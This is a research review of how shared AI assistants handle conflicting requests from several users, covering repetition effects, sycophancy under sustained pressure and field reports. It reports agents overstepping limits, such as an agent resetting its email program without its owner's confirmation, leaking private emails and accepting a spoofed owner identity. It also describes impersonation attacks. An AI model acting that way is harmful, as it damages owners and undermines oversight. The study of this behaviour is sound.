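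The improvement in accuracy is more informative. The system has an advantage because it checks and revises its replies using the same kind of test that determines the score. But GPT-4.1 nano had already reached 72% before any revision, so most of its gain came from the earlier steps.

The main drawback is extra computation, including many more tokens. In a chat with five people, the system needs five calls to write the replies in each round, plus some for planning, while the usual arrangement needs one. With DeepSeek, the access-control conversations still took 11% less time, because the calls run in parallel and each processes less text.

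### Two people with the same rank

A declared rank works best when there are few instructions to compare and one clearly outranks the others. The best models in Muses-Bench nearly always selected the right requests, and some WhoWins models followed a numbered rule in more than 90% of decided replies. Models follow rank less reliably when a task contains many conflicts, and titles or number formats can still interfere. Software can enforce permissions more strictly, but someone has to supply them.

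None of this helps if Ana and Ben have the same rank. The Muses-Bench instructions cover conflicts where one user has higher authority, but not ties. Under the ManyIH prompt, the later instruction wins a tie, but the benchmark never tests this rule because its competing instructions always have different ranks.

Harness-MU would have particular trouble with the two travellers, because its formal objective requires an action that satisfies every core goal of every top-ranked user, and no booking can do that for Ana and Ben. But its planning instructions are to follow every user with the highest authority. Because it writes the replies in separate calls, it could confirm the morning train to Ana and the evening train to Ben.

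The travel company could avoid the tie by ranking the account holder first. Many current models would probably follow a rule this simple, but the company would need a reason for favouring the account holder. Yang and colleagues argue that authority in real products should come from an explicit policy based on grounds such as ownership, delegation or consent, and that users should be able to contest the assistant's decision. If neither traveller has a better claim, the company could have the assistant hold the booking until they agree. It would need to build and test that behaviour separately, because these benchmarks mostly reward a model for identifying whose instruction takes priority or finding a time that suits everyone.

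## Experiments on repetition and sustained pressure

Suppose the travel company has its assistant hold the booking until Ana and Ben agree. Ben can still keep asking for the evening train. Repeating himself gains him nothing under OpenAI's published rule unless Ana has written in between, and the theory of unlimited repetition is consistent with either success or failure. Only experiments can show whether repeated requests work.

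Researchers have tested repetition in two ways. In one, they put several copies of a claim into a single prompt and the model answers once. In the other, a user pushes over several turns and the model answers each time. Most of these experiments use factual claims, because it is easy to tell when a model has abandoned a correct answer. Ben's request is harder to score, since neither train is the correct one.

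### Several copies in one prompt

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open-weight models choose between contradictory sources. Each prompt contained two small tables about the same invented person, building or event, which differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The model had to pick one of the two values, and the researchers measured how much naming the tables' sources changed the probability of each choice. Suppose a model picks the first value with a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If this rises to 65% when the first table is attributed to a government agency and the second to a social media user, its preference for the agency is 15 percentage points.

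The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals. The researchers then gave the social media side extra support in three ways, against a single government table.

| What the researchers added to the social media side | Average shift | Which side the models then preferred |
|---|---|---|
| A second copy of the table, from the same user | 30 points | Social media |
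| A second copy of the table, from a different user | 34 points | Social media |
| A second user's name above the one existing copy | 6 points | Government |

Adding a second copy had a much larger effect than adding a second person. WhoWins couldn't separate these effects because its agreeing sources all worded their instruction identically. If requests work like these facts, Ben would gain almost as much from sending his message twice as from persuading Cara to send it too, while one message signed by both of them would hardly help him. Under a rule that counted people, only Cara's support would help him.

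Schuster and colleagues also told the models to consider who supported each answer and not to let simple repetition influence them. This weakened the effect of the copies, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking of sources. A line in the travel company's system prompt about ignoring repeated requests might therefore help only partly. But the models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, and they might do better if allowed to reason first.

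*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) reports an even larger effect from a simpler test. The researchers gave models a false sentence, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. One variation, run on the Pythia family of research models (160 million to 12 billion parameters), repeated the false sentence two, four or eight times before the question. One extra copy was enough to make every size of Pythia favour the false answer in 85% to 97% of prompts. Further copies added little, which fits the theory that the effect of repetition levels off.

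This probably overstates the effect of a second request in a chat. Pythia models were not trained to follow instructions and only continue a text, and a text that has twice named London as Poland's capital is likely to do so a third time. Fouilhé and colleagues also found that a passage about plant cells, placed between the false sentence and the question, raised one Pythia model's rate of false answers from 29% to 93%. Since irrelevant text can have such a large effect, the effect of repeating the false sentence may not come from its content alone. True sentences about the capitals of other countries had the opposite effect, so content does matter to some extent. The plant-cell passage made false answers less common in many of the newer models, so they may not respond to a second copy as Pythia did.

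### The same words in more pieces

Software can create something like repetition by splitting one source's text into several records. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026), models answered yes-or-no questions using a list of records that contained conflicting evidence. The researchers presented the same 160 words from one source, in the same order, as either one record or four. Across four models and two collections of questions, splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. When the 160 words came from four sources, merging them into one record lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points.

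Four records also need more headings and separators than one. To control for this, Liu and colleagues built a version in which every prompt had the same six labelled slots and the same total length, and the 160 words filled either one slot or four. Spreading the words over four slots still helped in all 16 comparisons, but by only 1 to 13 points. Much of the original effect may therefore have come from the extra headings and separators.

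The direction of the effect also varied between models. In a later test with invented products, the researchers split one marketing campaign's material into four differently written records. This made three models 10 to 27 points more likely to favour the product, but Mistral-7B 4 points less likely. Order could also outweigh the effect. With four independent sources, using separate records instead of one shifted Qwen3-8B by +41 points in one order and −50 in the reverse order.

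Ben might send "evening please", "the late one", "after six" and "not the morning" as four quick messages or as one. An application might also merge his four messages before the model reads them. These results suggest that either decision could change how much his request counts, though not reliably in his favour. But the experiments concern evidence and included no requests.

### Pushing over several turns

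Researchers call it sycophancy when a model gives up a correct answer or endorses a view because the user pushes for it. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind Muses-Bench, measured it in eight current models with reasoning switched off. In each conversation, the user first asked a question neutrally and then pushed for a particular answer three times. In the plain repetition condition, the user only restated that answer, more directly each time. In 12 other conditions, the same pushes began with a fallacious argument or an emotional appeal. The main score was the share of final replies that endorsed the pushed answer, excluding conversations in which the model had endorsed it before any pressure.

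Plain repetition succeeded in 15.0% of conversations, slightly more often than fallacies (12.9%) or emotional appeals (13.2%). *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that also process images, which yielded more often when the wrong answer was simply stated than when it was backed by appeals to authority or consensus. The subject of the user's question mattered much more than the tactic they used.

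| Type of question | Share of conversations that ended with the pushed answer |
|---|---|
| Established fact | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzle in which one clue refutes the pushed answer | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzle in which at least four clues are needed | 29.7% |
| Quantity that nobody can know | 8.0% |
| Contested policy | 13.1% |
| Personal choice | 77.0% |

Ben's request most resembles a personal choice, because no fact or safety rule gives the model a reason to resist it. But the users in the study were deciding about their own lives, so endorsing their choice wasn't necessarily a mistake, whereas Ben's choice also binds Ana. The rates for personal choices also differed greatly between models, from 39% for Grok 4.3 to almost 100% for Gemini 3 Flash.

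When the assistant yielded, it usually did so at the first push. With all 13 conditions pooled, 84.0% of the adoptions that lasted to the final reply dated from the first push, 9.3% from the second and 6.6% from the third. If every push had been equally likely to succeed, the first would have accounted for only about 35%.

On the hard puzzles, Yang and colleagues also distinguished between models giving up an answer they knew and deferring to the user without knowing the answer. Models conceded in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve, and in 35.5% of those about puzzles they couldn't. Maximum reasoning eliminated concessions on puzzles and equations in both models that the researchers tested this way, because with it the models could solve nearly all of them. It helped less with personal choices, such as which train to take, where neither option was correct. Claude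 Sonnet 5's endorsement rate fell from 44% to 25%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's stayed at about 90%.

### Ten rounds of the same message

Answers changed much later in the conversation in a medical study. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) took 216 multiple-choice cases that GPT-4o had initially answered correctly and sent it the same challenge ten times, whereas the challenges in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* became increasingly direct.

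| Repeated challenge | Changed answer at least once | Average round of first change | Wrong after round ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare disagreement | 22.7% | 4.6 | 13.4% |
| The speaker is a physician | 9.7% | 6.0 | 6.9% |
| The speaker is a senior physician | 8.3% | 4.5 | 6.0% |
| Other physicians agree with the speaker | 15.7% | 5.2 | 13.9% |
| The speaker names a wrong answer | 16.0% | 4.6 | 15.9% |

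Bare disagreement changed GPT-4o's answer in the most cases, but the model often returned to its original answer. When the speaker named a specific wrong answer, it changed its answer in fewer cases, but nearly all of those were still wrong at the end. Ben's message is closer to naming a specific answer, because he names the train he wants.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that continued pressure can gradually weaken a correct decision even when the user adds no information. The table shows that GPT-4o often gave way after withstanding several identical challenges, but we can't tell from the averages whether each challenge made the next one more likely to work.

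### Chance over many tries

Persistence can succeed even if earlier attempts don't make later ones more likely to work. If every attempt has the same small chance of working, someone who makes ten attempts will succeed more often than someone who makes one. A constant chance of about 2.5% per round would match the bare-disagreement result. The probability of holding out for ten rounds is then 0.975 to the tenth power, or about 78%, so the model gives way in about 22% of cases.

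The timing fits too. The next table shows three ways in which about 227 of every 1,000 cases could change within ten rounds. In "early yielding", 84% of the first changes happen in round one and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine. In "constant chance", the same share of the cases that have not yet changed does so in each round. In "wearing down", that share rises in equal steps from 0.5% in round one to 4.6% in round ten.

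| Pattern | First changes in round 1 | First changes in round 10 | Average round of first change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early yielding | 191 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Constant chance | 25 | 20 | 5.3 |
| Wearing down | 5 | 37 | 6.8 |

GPT-4o's average of 4.6 under bare disagreement is closest to what a constant chance of yielding would produce. It is clearly too late for early yielding, and too early for this version of wearing down. The average was later in the physician condition, at 6.0, but that condition had only about 21 cases, so luck could easily explain the difference.

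A constant overall rate doesn't prove that repetition has no cumulative effect on an individual case. The cases in which the model is least certain tend to change first, leaving those that are harder to change. If repetition gradually made each of those easier to change, the two effects could cancel out and keep the overall rate flat. A better test would count the cases that change for the first time in each round and compare that number with the number in conversations where the user repeats the question without objecting.

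Repeating a request can help Ben even if each attempt is no more likely to work than the last. With a 2.5% chance per request, he would succeed 7% of the time with three requests, 22% with ten and 40% with twenty. Ana would be protected only by whatever makes each request unlikely to work. Temporary changes would also matter if the assistant bought the tickets as soon as it gave way. An answer that returns to normal in the next round does a patient little harm if nobody has acted on it, but buying a non-refundable ticket is harder to reverse.

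### Why the timing differs

The two studies measure different things. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* scores the final reply, so its main figure leaves out models that gave way and then recovered. Counting an endorsement after any push raises the rate from 13.2% to 16.5%, so about a fifth of the conversations that yielded had recovered by the end. In the medical study, bare disagreement was the most successful challenge when measured by answers that changed at some point (22.7%), but measured by wrong answers at the end, it would be less successful than naming a wrong answer (13.4% against 15.9%). *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) avoids mixing these measures up by recording both the turn of the first flip and the total number of flips.

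The content of each turn matters too. Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, sent 60 models from 13 companies nine prewritten conversations, each with four increasingly forceful user messages. A model "folded" if it gave up a stated position in any reply, even temporarily. The timing depended heavily on the scene:

- When the user wanted a doctor's note for a day they hadn't been ill, 94% of folds came in the first reply. These models complied before the user had applied any pressure.
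- When the user planned to quit work for day trading, every fold came in the third or fourth reply.
- When the user wanted to leave nursing school to run an online shop, about four-fifths of folds came in the third reply.

In the nursing-school scene, the third message asks the model to "just be happy for me". Several OpenAI models that had warned the user twice then apologised for the warnings. Accumulated pressure might have caused these late folds, but so might the new request, which would perhaps have worked just as well in the first message. Because every model received the messages in the same order, the experiment can't separate the two explanations. In most of the scene's late folds, the model withdrew its warning without endorsing the plan, which many people would consider reasonable.

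Newer models folded less often in both sets of scenes. GPT-4o's age (it was first released in 2024) may help explain why it gave way so readily in the medical study, though it doesn't explain the timing. Parikh chose scenes on which models disagreed, so the overall fold rates (22% in the first set and 34% in the second) don't show how often models give way in ordinary use.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, gives the closest comparison of early and late effects because it keeps the items and models the same. Nine models acted as judges of, for instance, whether a text was toxic, and then faced ten turns of pressure. In four conditions, a scripted user repeated one type of challenge. In another, a second language model wrote a new argument each turn in response to the conversation. The judges gave either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 1 to 5, and a score generally had to move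 at least two points to count as a change.

| Challenge | Yes/no verdicts changed, turn 1 → turn 10 | Scores changed, turn 1 → turn 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% → 26.7% | 0.5% → 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% → 24.0% | 5.8% → 10.0% |
| Expert authority | 21.5% → 26.0% | 6.2% → 12.7% |
| Claim that three reviewers disagree | 32.3% → 43.5% | 22.0% → 39.6% |
| New arguments from a second model | 30.5% → 54.5% | 10.2% → 44.5% |

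When a counterargument was repeated, most of the changes in yes-or-no verdicts had happened after one turn. The 1-to-5 scores changed more gradually, partly because a judge could move one point before it moved two. A booking resembles a yes-or-no verdict because the assistant must choose a train, but scoring how far each reply leaned towards Ben could show gradual movement in the same conversations.

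Repeating a mild challenge had little further effect on average after the second turn, while new arguments kept changing more verdicts until the tenth. The privacy losses in Muses-Bench also grew over several rounds in which users could try new pretexts. Someone who keeps finding new things to say may therefore be much more effective than someone who repeats the same sentence, even though both would seem persistent to Ana. But variety isn't the only factor, since rotating between the four scripted challenges worked less well on average than repeating the claim about three reviewers.

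These percentages should be compared with a baseline, because a judge can change its verdict without any pressure. When the researchers repeated the question, added random characters or reversed the order of two arguments, 2% to 9% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. They had also selected difficult, borderline items, and on an ordinary sample from one collection, the rate of changes under scripted pressure was 5 to 13 percentage points lower.

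The experiments are consistent with both early yielding and later change. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) argues that sycophancy is present after one step and then compounds as each biased message shifts the model further. That may be true in some conversations, but *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* found few late changes among current models, and a constant chance of changing at each turn would explain GPT-4o's late changes without compounding.

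### When giving way is reasonable

A good assistant changes its mind when it has reason to. If it has planned a morning journey and Ben says the railway has cancelled that train, it should check, and if it can't, it should probably take his word seriously. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that sycophancy is often an excessive form of this useful behaviour, in which the model treats the user's assertion as evidence but gives it too much weight.

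Researchers tested four current models on multiple-choice questions and added a claim that supported a wrong answer. Models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than from the user, and more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's. It made little difference whether the model expected the user to see its reply, which suggests that a wish to please the user isn't the main explanation.

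Making an assistant firmer with users can also make it less responsive to good evidence. Claude Opus 5 followed the user's suggestions 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also followed credible sources much less often, at 27% compared with 98%. Half of the suggestions in this comparison were correct, so some of that resistance meant rejecting good corrections. When the researchers removed 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy from each of two small open-weight models, the models became less sycophantic but also less responsive to experts, reference works and tools. A travel assistant that was harder for Ben to pressure might also be slower to believe him about a cancelled train.

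Repeating a message gives an assistant no reason to update its beliefs unless the repetition adds evidence. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 10% chance that the morning train is cancelled. Ben says that it is, and people in his position report such things correctly 80% of the time, whether the train is running or not. His message is four times as likely if the train is cancelled (80%) as if it isn't (20%). Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the odds by four, from 1:9 to 4:9, which raises the probability to 31%. If Cara independently reports the same thing, it rises to 64%. If Ben keeps repeating his message, and would have done so whether or not he was right, it should stay at 31%. An assistant that counted three copies of his message as independent reports would reach 88%.

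Shapira and colleagues judge an update by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct. By that standard, a change after the first objection can be reasonable, because disagreement gives the model some reason to check its answer. Changes were concentrated after the first push, which is consistent with this but doesn't show that the models gave the objection the right weight. In *Jagged Judges*, 56% to 63% of the changes under scripted pressure moved away from the correct answer. A 30-point shift from a second copy of the same table is much harder to defend, as is a change of diagnosis on the fifth identical message when the first four hadn't justified one.

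Repetition sometimes conveys more than how much someone cares. Someone who has read the assistant's counterargument and still insists may know something they haven't explained. The assistant could ask Ben why he is insisting. It could then weigh his reason instead of counting his requests, and Ana could respond to that reason.

Developers may also be able to make a model less sensitive to repetition without making it ignore sources. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B to answer a prompt containing a repeated table as the original model did without the repetition. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by 79% in a test of government sources against unattributed information, while retaining 73% of the original preference for government sources. The experiment used one small model and an artificial task, but it suggests that making a model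 resist repetition needn't do as much harm as making it resist everything a user says.

### A persistent user and a quiet one

All of these multi-turn experiments test whether a model keeps its answer or position when a single user pushes against it. When Ben repeats his request, he is competing with Ana's request, and the assistant may have no answer of its own to defend. This could make it easier for Ben to sway the assistant, as it did for users pushing models on puzzles the models couldn't solve. Or Ana's request might remind the assistant that a second person has a claim, a reminder that none of the single-user conversations contained. The existing results don't show which is more likely.

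A limited search of research papers found no direct test of a persistent user against a quiet one. The nearest studies look at AI facilitators in group decisions. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) measures how unequally three people took turns while allocating money to charity, and finds that the facilitator had little effect on the balance. It doesn't measure whether the facilitator favoured whoever spoke most. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), the AI facilitator addressed particular group members in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators. This might help a quiet person to speak, but the group made the decision, not the AI.

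*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) examines how AI models represent speakers when they summarize debates. Most of the models tested represented speakers differently depending on when they spoke, and two entirely left out many speakers from the middle of a debate. Someone who speaks three times is likely to occupy several positions in the debate, so a persistent speaker could benefit from this position bias even if repetition itself had no effect.

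The missing experiment would need to separate repetition from the other things that change when Ben writes more. It could start with these versions, all using separate user messages:

| Version | Messages, in order | What it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| One request | Ana asks for the morning train, then Ben asks for the evening one | The result without persistence |
| Three requests | Ana asks once, then Ben asks three times | Persistence, together with longer text |
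| Neutral messages | Ana asks once, then Ben writes two irrelevant messages of the same length before asking once | Length and frequent speaking, without repeated requests |
| Three people | Ana asks once, then Ben, Cara and Dev each ask for the evening train | Whether more people count for more than more copies |
| Ana last | Ben asks three times, then Ana asks once | Whether repetition can overcome a later request |

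The central comparison is between "Three requests" and "Neutral messages". In both, Ben writes three times, the text is equally long, and his last message asks for the evening train. "Ana last" needs a similar control in which Ben writes two neutral messages and asks once before Ana does. Researchers would also have to swap the two travellers' names and wishes, as in an order-swap test.

A second part could let the assistant reply after each message. The researchers would need to write some of those replies in advance, because an assistant that has told Ana "I'll book the morning train" has committed to a choice, unlike one that has said "I'll wait until you agree". In each round, they could record whether the assistant booked a train, proposed a compromise or asked the travellers to decide. They could also vary whether Ana responds or stays silent, and whether Ben repeats the same sentence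 or adds a reason.

The test would need many conversations because the effect may be small. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 50% chance of getting the evening train from a 60% chance takes nearly 400 independent runs of each version, preferably spread over many kinds of decision. If Ben got his way no more often in "Three requests" than in "Neutral messages", his extra requests would have given him no advantage beyond that of writing more and writing last.

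## Reports from shared assistants in real use

In real use, people choose their own words and decide when to ask again. Researchers can find conflicts there that no benchmark contains, but they can rarely change one factor at a time, and they may hear of a conflict only because something went wrong. The reports below show what can happen, but not how often a shared assistant follows one person over another.

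### Agents with one owner and many visitors

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six AI agents for two weeks on two Discord chat servers. Each agent had an owner who had set it up and controlled its permissions, but other people could also write to it. The agents could run programs, send email and save notes for later. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers talked to the agents, often trying to make them fail.

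The paper describes eleven cases, most of them failures by the agents, and five more in which the agents withstood an attack. These counts don't give a failure rate, because the researchers set out to show that serious weaknesses exist and didn't document every unsuccessful attempt. Several researchers tried to pass as an agent's owner and failed before one succeeded.

In one case, a visitor asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret and then to delete the email that mentioned it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept asking, it suggested resetting its whole email program, and did so after she confirmed. The reset cut off Ash's access to the mailbox but left the email on the provider's server. Ash had not asked its owner to confirm this drastic step, and the owner had to set up the program again.

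Another visitor complained of a privacy breach, said time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash supplied 124 records, most of them unrelated to the visitor, and later supplied the text of nine unrelated emails.

In both cases an agent complied with a visitor against its owner's interests, but the paper reports no opposing instruction from the owner. Shapira (2026) writes on the project's website that the agents also had "a mandate to be helpful to any researcher who asked". Some of their compliance may have come from following that mandate too broadly, not from ranking visitors above owners.

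### An hour of complaints

The case closest to a persistent Ben began with a real mistake by Ash, which had published a document naming six researchers without their consent. When one of them complained, Ash apologised and offered to remove his name, but he rejected this and each later offer as inadequate. Ash went on to remove all the researchers' names from its saved notes, show him a record of the changes and agree to leave the server. It also announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, but replied whenever someone new addressed it.

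Ash conceded some things, but after first offering to delete its entire memory file, it refused, and it kept refusing even when another agent argued for deletion. After more than an hour, the owner wrote that the server belonged to Ash and that it should remove anyone who wanted Ash gone, and Ash immediately agreed to stay.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful and to respond to distress made Ash easier to exploit. The transcript fits that explanation, but the effect of persistence can't be separated from that of the complaint itself. The researcher had a genuine grievance and kept changing his demands, whereas Ben repeats the same request. The owner's success is just as ambiguous, because he had the highest authority and also wrote last. To separate authority from recency, the researcher would have had to object again after the owner's message, and another trial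 would have had to put the owner's message first.

The paper concludes that agents default to whoever speaks "most urgently, recently, or coercively". The cases fit this conclusion, but urgency, recency and coercion often occurred together, and no case varied only one of them.

One case does narrow down the cause. A researcher whom Ash had already refused posed as the owner in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID didn't match and refused again. The researcher then used the same false identity in a new private channel, where Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation or its own suspicions. This time Ash accepted the identity and carried out destructive requests. The person and the displayed name were the same, so the missing history probably mattered, though the requests weren't identical. An assistant can thus lose a reason to distrust someone, just as it can lose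 Ana's early message, when the text is no longer in its context.

### When the agents held firm

Persistent requests often failed. One agent refused more than fourteen variations of a request that used fake system settings and claims of special authority. Another refused to forge an email's sender, although the researcher insisted that the exercise was harmless. A third had already disclosed private emails to a visitor but refused to alter the stored messages for him, though he tried several times to persuade it.

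One visitor also sent two agents, Doug and Mira, the same request to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied, even though they ran on the same model and had the same owner. When the agents later discussed the request, Doug described it as part of a suspicious pattern, and Mira said it would stop complying with such requests from the visitor. Their earlier conversations differed, so the different outcomes may not have been due to chance. But someone who had seen only one of the transcripts could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about how this model treats visitors.

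### How households settled conflicts

The agents' owners clearly outranked their visitors, but people who live together often have no such ranking. They shared thermostats, lights and voice assistants before they shared language models.

Early products managed shared use mainly through accounts. Jang, Chhabra and Prasad (2017) observed in *Enabling Multi-user Controls in Smart Home Devices* that a device often belonged to one family member's account although the whole home used it, and that most devices gave each person either complete access or none. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *More rules for the intelligent household* reports that researchers who surveyed 425 US users found that products rarely offered any role beyond administrator and sometimes guest. These rules determined who could give a command, but not which of two permitted commands the device should follow when they conflicted.

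Geeng and Roesner (2019), in *Who's In Control*, studied how people who share a smart home deal with each other. Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021), in *We Just Use What They Give Us*, distinguished "pilot users", who introduce new functions to the home, from "passenger users", who don't. The person who configured the devices often ended up with more control over them.

*You Can't Just Automate It* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed examples from visits to 21 Taiwanese families, where the researchers interviewed parents and children separately.

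| What decided the outcome | What happened in one family |
|---|---|
| The latest command, then giving in | A husband limited the water heater to 42°C. In winter his wife raised it to 50°C, and he turned it back down. She eventually gave in and got used to adjusting it before each shower. |
| Who set up the device | A husband sometimes disabled a control so that his wife couldn't turn on the lights by voice in the morning. She thought the assistant was broken. |
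| Whose phone held the settings | A wife had to use her husband's phone to change the air conditioner's schedule. |
| Whose voice the device recognised | Google Home responded best to an eight-year-old boy and worst to his mother, who asked him to repeat her commands. |

The water heater followed the latest command because it stored only one temperature. Either spouse could override the other, so the outcome depended on who was willing to keep changing it. With the lights, however, the husband's earlier decision prevailed over his wife's later command because hers never took effect. The latest command therefore prevailed only among people whose commands the device would accept.

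*Agents of Chaos* describes a similar case, in which a visitor persuaded the assistant Ash to adopt written rules that the visitor could keep editing. Ash later removed people from the server because the rules listed them as banned. Someone who writes a shared assistant's standing instructions may not need to send the last message or repeat a request.

Other interviews suggest that whoever sets up the device also controls it in some other families. A participant in *Control in Context* (2026), a study by Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues, said his wife couldn't change a routine he had added in one app. In *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), an interview study of domestic workers in the UK, men often controlled the smart devices in the workers' own households. One participant said a man in her family believed he should control the cameras because he saw himself as the head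 of the family.

Some families avoided choosing whose preference to follow. In one of the Taiwanese homes, children who found 27°C too warm went to their father's room, which he kept at about 22°C. Ana and Ben can't separate like this if they need to travel together.

These reports come from small samples and people's own accounts of their homes, so they show how people settle conflicts but not how common each method is. The devices also worked differently from a language model. A heater replaces one setting with another, while a model reads both requests and could propose a compromise.

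### Group chats and shared accounts

There is little field evidence on newer assistants in group chats. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes a personal AI agent called Liv that joined nine existing chats among friends, seven on WhatsApp and two on Signal, with about fifteen to twenty people in total. The six main groups each developed their own norms, from formal consent procedures to treating Liv as something to test. One of twelve interviewees thought that agents were more sycophantic in groups than in private conversations. If so, an assistant might agree with one user more readily when another is present, but this is one person's impression and doesn't show which group member an agent would favour.

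*Botender* (2025) had groups on Discord design a shared bot over five days. Each group had to deploy at least three tasks that suited its community's needs and values. This process lets people agree on rules before the bot acts on them. But only the study's participants designed the bot, so the other members of each server were in much the same position as passenger users at home.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, review 58 studies of assistants that were designed for one user but came to involve others. Some people who shared an account edited their prompts, deleted their history or moved to a private account because they expected others to look. Some parents screened their children's prompts or required permission before use. One person can therefore get their way before the assistant receives any conflicting instruction,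 and a transcript would show only the instruction that remained.

The review counts 118 examples of risk, including 21 in which authority or control over resources broke down. Only six of the 118 involved households and families. Chen and colleagues warn that these numbers reflect what researchers wrote about, not how often problems occur in use. One paper, *Agents of Chaos*, supplied eight of the examples.

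### What people expect a shared assistant to do

No published survey appears to directly address whose instruction a shared AI assistant should follow when two users disagree. The survey of 425 US users was about who should have access to which functions. *A User-Centric Evaluation of Smart Home Resolution Approaches for Conflicts Between Routines* comes closer, but it covers automations that people set up in advance, not requests made in a conversation.

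A mother in the Taiwanese study asked, when everyone wants to control the same device, "who should it listen to?" She answered that the family first has to agree on matters such as the right temperature, and that someone always has to compromise. Her answer supports having the assistant wait for Ana and Ben to agree, but it is one person's view.

A survey could describe the two travellers and vary who wrote last, who asked more often and who holds the account. The answers should include "ask them to agree" and "book neither train", because respondents forced to choose between Ana and Ben couldn't say that neither should win yet. Researchers should also tell some respondents that they are Ana and others that they are Ben, because people might like a rule that the latest message wins until they imagine having written first.

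### What usage data would have to record

To measure whose instructions a shared assistant follows in practice, researchers would need a sample of ordinary shared conversations, not just complaints. Suppose a company receives 50 reports that its assistant followed the wrong person. If people reported every failure, the failure rate would be 50% if users had 100 conflicts but 0.5% if they had 10,000. People who never noticed that the assistant had dropped their request couldn't report it.

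For each conflict, the data should include:

- the exact text the model read, including system messages and saved notes, and anything that truncation had removed
- who wrote each message, when they wrote it and what authority they had
- the assistant's reply and any action it took
- whether anyone later objected or reversed the action

Even a small deployment produces a lot of material. The project's *Memory Dashboard* (2026) reports that three of the agents in *Agents of Chaos* wrote 707 files in 335 sessions over 22 days. Someone would still have to find the conflicts in records like these and judge who had authority in each one.

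Researchers couldn't tell from detailed logs alone why an assistant followed one person's instruction over another's. If managers tend to speak last, a model that defers to managers will appear to favour the latest message. To study real requests under laboratory controls, researchers could replay a stored conversation as an order-swap test, using the same model version and disconnecting its tools so that it couldn't make a real booking. They could also replace Ben's repeated requests with neutral messages.

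Researchers can't rearrange every conversation, because people respond to each other. "No, the evening one" makes little sense before Ana has asked for the morning. The best requests to reorder would be those that two people sent at almost the same moment, before either had read the other's. Network delays would sometimes determine which request came first, so even without a replay, researchers could compare many such pairs to see whether the assistant usually followed the first or the second. They would have to check that one person's faster connection didn't consistently put their messages first.

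The logs would also omit wishes that nobody typed. The wife who gave in over the water heater still wanted hotter water, but a record of its settings wouldn't show that she had stopped arguing. Researchers would have to ask each person separately what they had wanted and whether they had given up asking for it.

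## Whether assistants say that they dropped an instruction

If Ana finds out that the assistant has booked the evening train, she can object before they travel. OpenAI's published rules let a model ignore a superseded instruction without mentioning it, so whether she finds out depends on what the assistant writes. An assistant can fail to tell her in three ways, which need different remedies.

| What goes wrong | What happens in the group chat | What might help |
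|---|---|---|
| The model fails to notice the conflict | It treats Ben's message as an update to a single plan | Better detection, or a separate check before the reply |
| The model notices but doesn't say so | Its reasoning weighs both trains, but its reply only confirms the evening one | An instruction to report conflicts |
| The model can't explain its choice | It tells Ana that Ben's request was more urgent, when what mattered was that he wrote last | Experiments that test what changes the choice |

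### Asking about a conflict and setting a task

Lee and colleagues compared what models say about a conflict between personas of equal authority when asked and what they say while working on a task. They used eight pairs of personas, such as a buyer and a seller, a conservative and a progressive, and a maximally helpful assistant and a safety-first one. Each pair had 20 tasks, ten designed for each persona. In one task, a model told to be both a bold risk-taker and a cautious risk-avoider had to say whether to bet a day's income at the horse races.

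Five small to mid-sized models, including Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, answered every task three times, with the personas in both orders and the prompt in three wordings. Another model, DeepSeek-v3.2, judged the roughly 14,400 replies. The researchers also asked each model directly whether the two personas were compatible.

| What the reply says about the conflict | Direct question | Ordinary task |
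|---|---|---|
| The two personas' demands can't both be met | 33% | 7% |
| There is some tension between them | 63% | 43% |
| Nothing | 4% | 50% |

Models mentioned the conflict in 96% of replies to the direct question, so they can usually recognise it. They may not have noticed it during the tasks, when no question pointed them to it. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap between the two settings, nearly always mentioning the conflict when asked but rarely while working. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the most likely to mention it unprompted.

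The prompts may also have discouraged the model from mentioning that its instructions conflicted. All three wordings told it to answer as a single person or identity, and such a remark would have broken that role. A travel assistant has no such role to maintain, so it might be more likely to tell Ana and Ben that it dropped an instruction.

### Taking a side and splitting the difference

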